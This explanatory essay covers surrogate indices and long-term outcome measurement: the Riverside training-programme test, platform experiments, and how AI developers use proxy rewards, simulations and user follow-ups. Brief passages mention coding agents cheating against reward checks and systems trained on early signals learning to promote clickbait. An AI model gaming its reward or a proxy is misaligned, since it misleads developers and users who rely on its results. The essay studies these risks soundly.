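Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. If, in the older data, each extra point in maths was associated with $100 more in yearly earnings and each extra point in reading with $50, the estimated effect on earnings is 4 × $100 + 2 × $50, or $500 a year.

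The method needs three assumptions. The first is that the treated and control groups are comparable, which random assignment ensures. The second, surrogacy, is that the treatment affects the outcome only in ways that the early measurements capture. This assumption corresponds to Prentice's fourth condition for clinical surrogates and is more plausible with several measurements than with one. The third, comparability, is that the early measurements predict the outcome equally well in the old data and the new experiment. Nobody can test these assumptions with the two datasets alone, because neither contains both the treatment and the long-term outcome.

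Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California, where the long-term results were already known. Over nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers hid the later Riverside results and built the index from data on 13,725 people in three other parts of California. The table compares the index's estimate with a naive estimate, which assumes that the effect so far will continue.

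| Months of data from Riverside | Naive estimate | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 9 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 18 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 36 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

After 18 months, the index was close to the nine-year result. The naive estimate was almost twice as high because the programme's effect later faded. For quarterly earnings, the index gave an effect of $239, and the true effect was $249.

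The comparability assumption failed when tested, because among people with the same background and the same first 18 months, long-term employment was about one point lower in Riverside than elsewhere. The index could still be accurate if this gap is the same for treated and untreated people, since it would then cancel out when the two groups are compared. The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Without surrogacy, the 18-month data are consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. Without comparability, the range is −7.6 to +19.4 points.

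Later business studies had encouraging results over shorter periods. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that estimates from a surrogate index soon became indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. Targeting customers to maximise early revenue directly did not detectably improve on the existing policy.

### What online platforms have learned

Online platforms test thousands of changes a year on randomly chosen users, usually for less than three months, although they care about results over much longer periods. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities agreed on at a workshop. Their main example is using the first-week effect of a change to a ranking algorithm to predict its effect on use after six months. The paper suggests that developers may face a similar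 problem when they adjust a chatbot.

Most participants thought that a change rarely has opposite effects in the short and long run. Across 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Participants also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the early value of the measure they care about. The platforms mostly judge a surrogate by whether it leads to the right decision. By that standard, the same approach also worked in Riverside, where the naive estimate was nearly double the true effect but correctly showed that the programme helped.

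Early results sometimes reverse, which matters when AI systems are trained on them. For a random group of users, Facebook removed some quality signals from its ranking algorithm, including those that detect clickbait. After a month these users were more active than others, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time fell by 0.5% in three weeks but rose above the comparison group's within three months. A system trained on the early results would have learned to promote clickbait.

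Surrogates can also stop predicting long-term outcomes once people try to raise them. One participant gave the example of a platform where users who are active after seven days tend to be active after 60. If the platform starts sending everyone a notification every seven days, more users will be active after seven days, but not necessarily after 60. Training an AI model on a surrogate carries a similar risk, because training reinforces whatever behaviour raises the reward.

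The workshop therefore concluded that there is no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment. Even a few can show whether a surrogate predicts the long-term outcome, but only for changes similar to the ones tested. Platforms also tend to stop experiments early when the results look very good or very bad, so the experiments that run long are not a representative sample.

### What AI developers already do

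Developers already use substitutes for the final outcome. *The Verification Horizon* describes four sources of reward for coding agents: automated tests, lists of criteria for judging web pages, users, and an AI agent that checks long tasks. All four can provide a reward within a training cycle. The paper reports that better-designed checks reduced cheating and improved results, but that no fixed reward stays effective as the model becomes more capable. A substitute that was accurate for one model can therefore fail for its successor.

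Researchers have also trained models on people's reactions during ordinary use, such as corrections and follow-up questions. This feedback arrives quickly and costs little to collect, but it mostly reflects how good an answer seemed at the time. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) examines when a small model learns from user feedback during deployment and when its performance declines.

Simulation can shorten the wait for outcomes. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) describes a simulated food wholesaler where a model makes the purchasing decisions for 90 simulated days. If the model fails to deliver what a restaurant ordered, the restaurant orders less in later weeks. Only three of 16 leading models earned more on average than a fixed buying rule. Across 323 runs of nine models where customers reacted this way,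 the model noted the connection between missed deliveries and falling orders in 21% of runs. It also protected all its customers within three days of the note in only 4% of runs.

Bansal and colleagues then trained an open model, Qwen3.8-27B. They restarted the simulation from days in the leading models' past runs and let the new model choose its own actions, which avoids labels that describe an older model. In a business the model had not seen, the share of runs with losses above $10,000 fell from 25% to 8%. Average profit rose by $1,489, but the standard error was $1,133, so the increase could be chance. An earlier attempt to reward good daily stock decisions had raised the daily score but worsened the 90-day result.

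A simulation can only teach consequences that its designers built into it. Designers can reasonably do this for a wholesaler, because people know how customers react to missed deliveries, but it is much harder for the long-term effects of medical or political advice.

### Asking users later, and other proposals

An assistant could also ask users some weeks later whether its advice worked. Developers already hear from some users, such as those who complain or return with a follow-up question, but nobody seems to have published results from a system that routinely asks. If the effects of advice take three months on average to appear, about 39% would be visible after six weeks, compared with 4% if the average is three years.

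As with other user ratings, the people who reply wouldn't be representative, so developers would have to follow up with those who don't. Users also can't tell what would have happened without the advice, since someone who found a job after using an assistant might have found it anyway. If developers randomly assigned users to two versions of a model and compared the two groups' answers after six weeks, they could see which version helped more. The six-week answers could then serve as one of the early measurements in a surrogate index.

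Experts or other AI models can judge answers before the outcomes are known, and late outcomes may be more useful for improving these judges than for training the model directly. A judge has to evaluate plans from any source, so a three-year-old plan with a known result is still a useful example, even if the model that wrote it is no longer in use. If a judge gave each of 100 old plans an 80% chance of success and only 50 succeeded, developers could lower its scores for similar plans. This works less well for new kinds of plan, and it can't show whether the judge was right to reject a plan that nobody tried.

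### Can frequent correction replace long-term labels?

A system that can change course often may not need to predict the distant future. A farmer who adjusts irrigation every day gets more use from tomorrow's weather forecast than from next year's. An AI system that manages a warehouse can make a small mistake, observe the result within days and correct it. This argument is good for many tasks, and developers can strengthen it by designing systems whose actions are easy to reverse.

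Training depends on early signals that point in the same direction as the eventual outcomes. In Facebook's experiment, a team that adjusted its approach every month based on user activity would have kept moving in the wrong direction.

Correction also fails when the harm is permanent. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a month, 1% of them cause irreversible harm, and the harm takes an average of three years to appear. The number of harmful decisions made before anyone notices depends on how the delays vary.

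| | Delays vary, at a constant rate | Every delay is exactly three years |
|---|---|---|
| First harm expected to appear | after about 3 months | after 3 years |
| Harmful decisions by then | about 27 | about 360 |
| Ten harms expected to have appeared | after about 9 months | after 3 years and 1 month |
| Harmful decisions by then | about 88 | about 370 |

The shortest delay before a harm appears matters as much as the average delay. If some harms appear quickly, developers can detect the problem early in a widely used system, even when the average delay is long. If no harm can appear for three years, frequent checks will find nothing in that time, and a developer that releases a model every six months could repeat the mistake in six models. Long-term labels, or restrictions on what the system may do until those labels arrive, are most valuable where harm is permanent and has no early signs.
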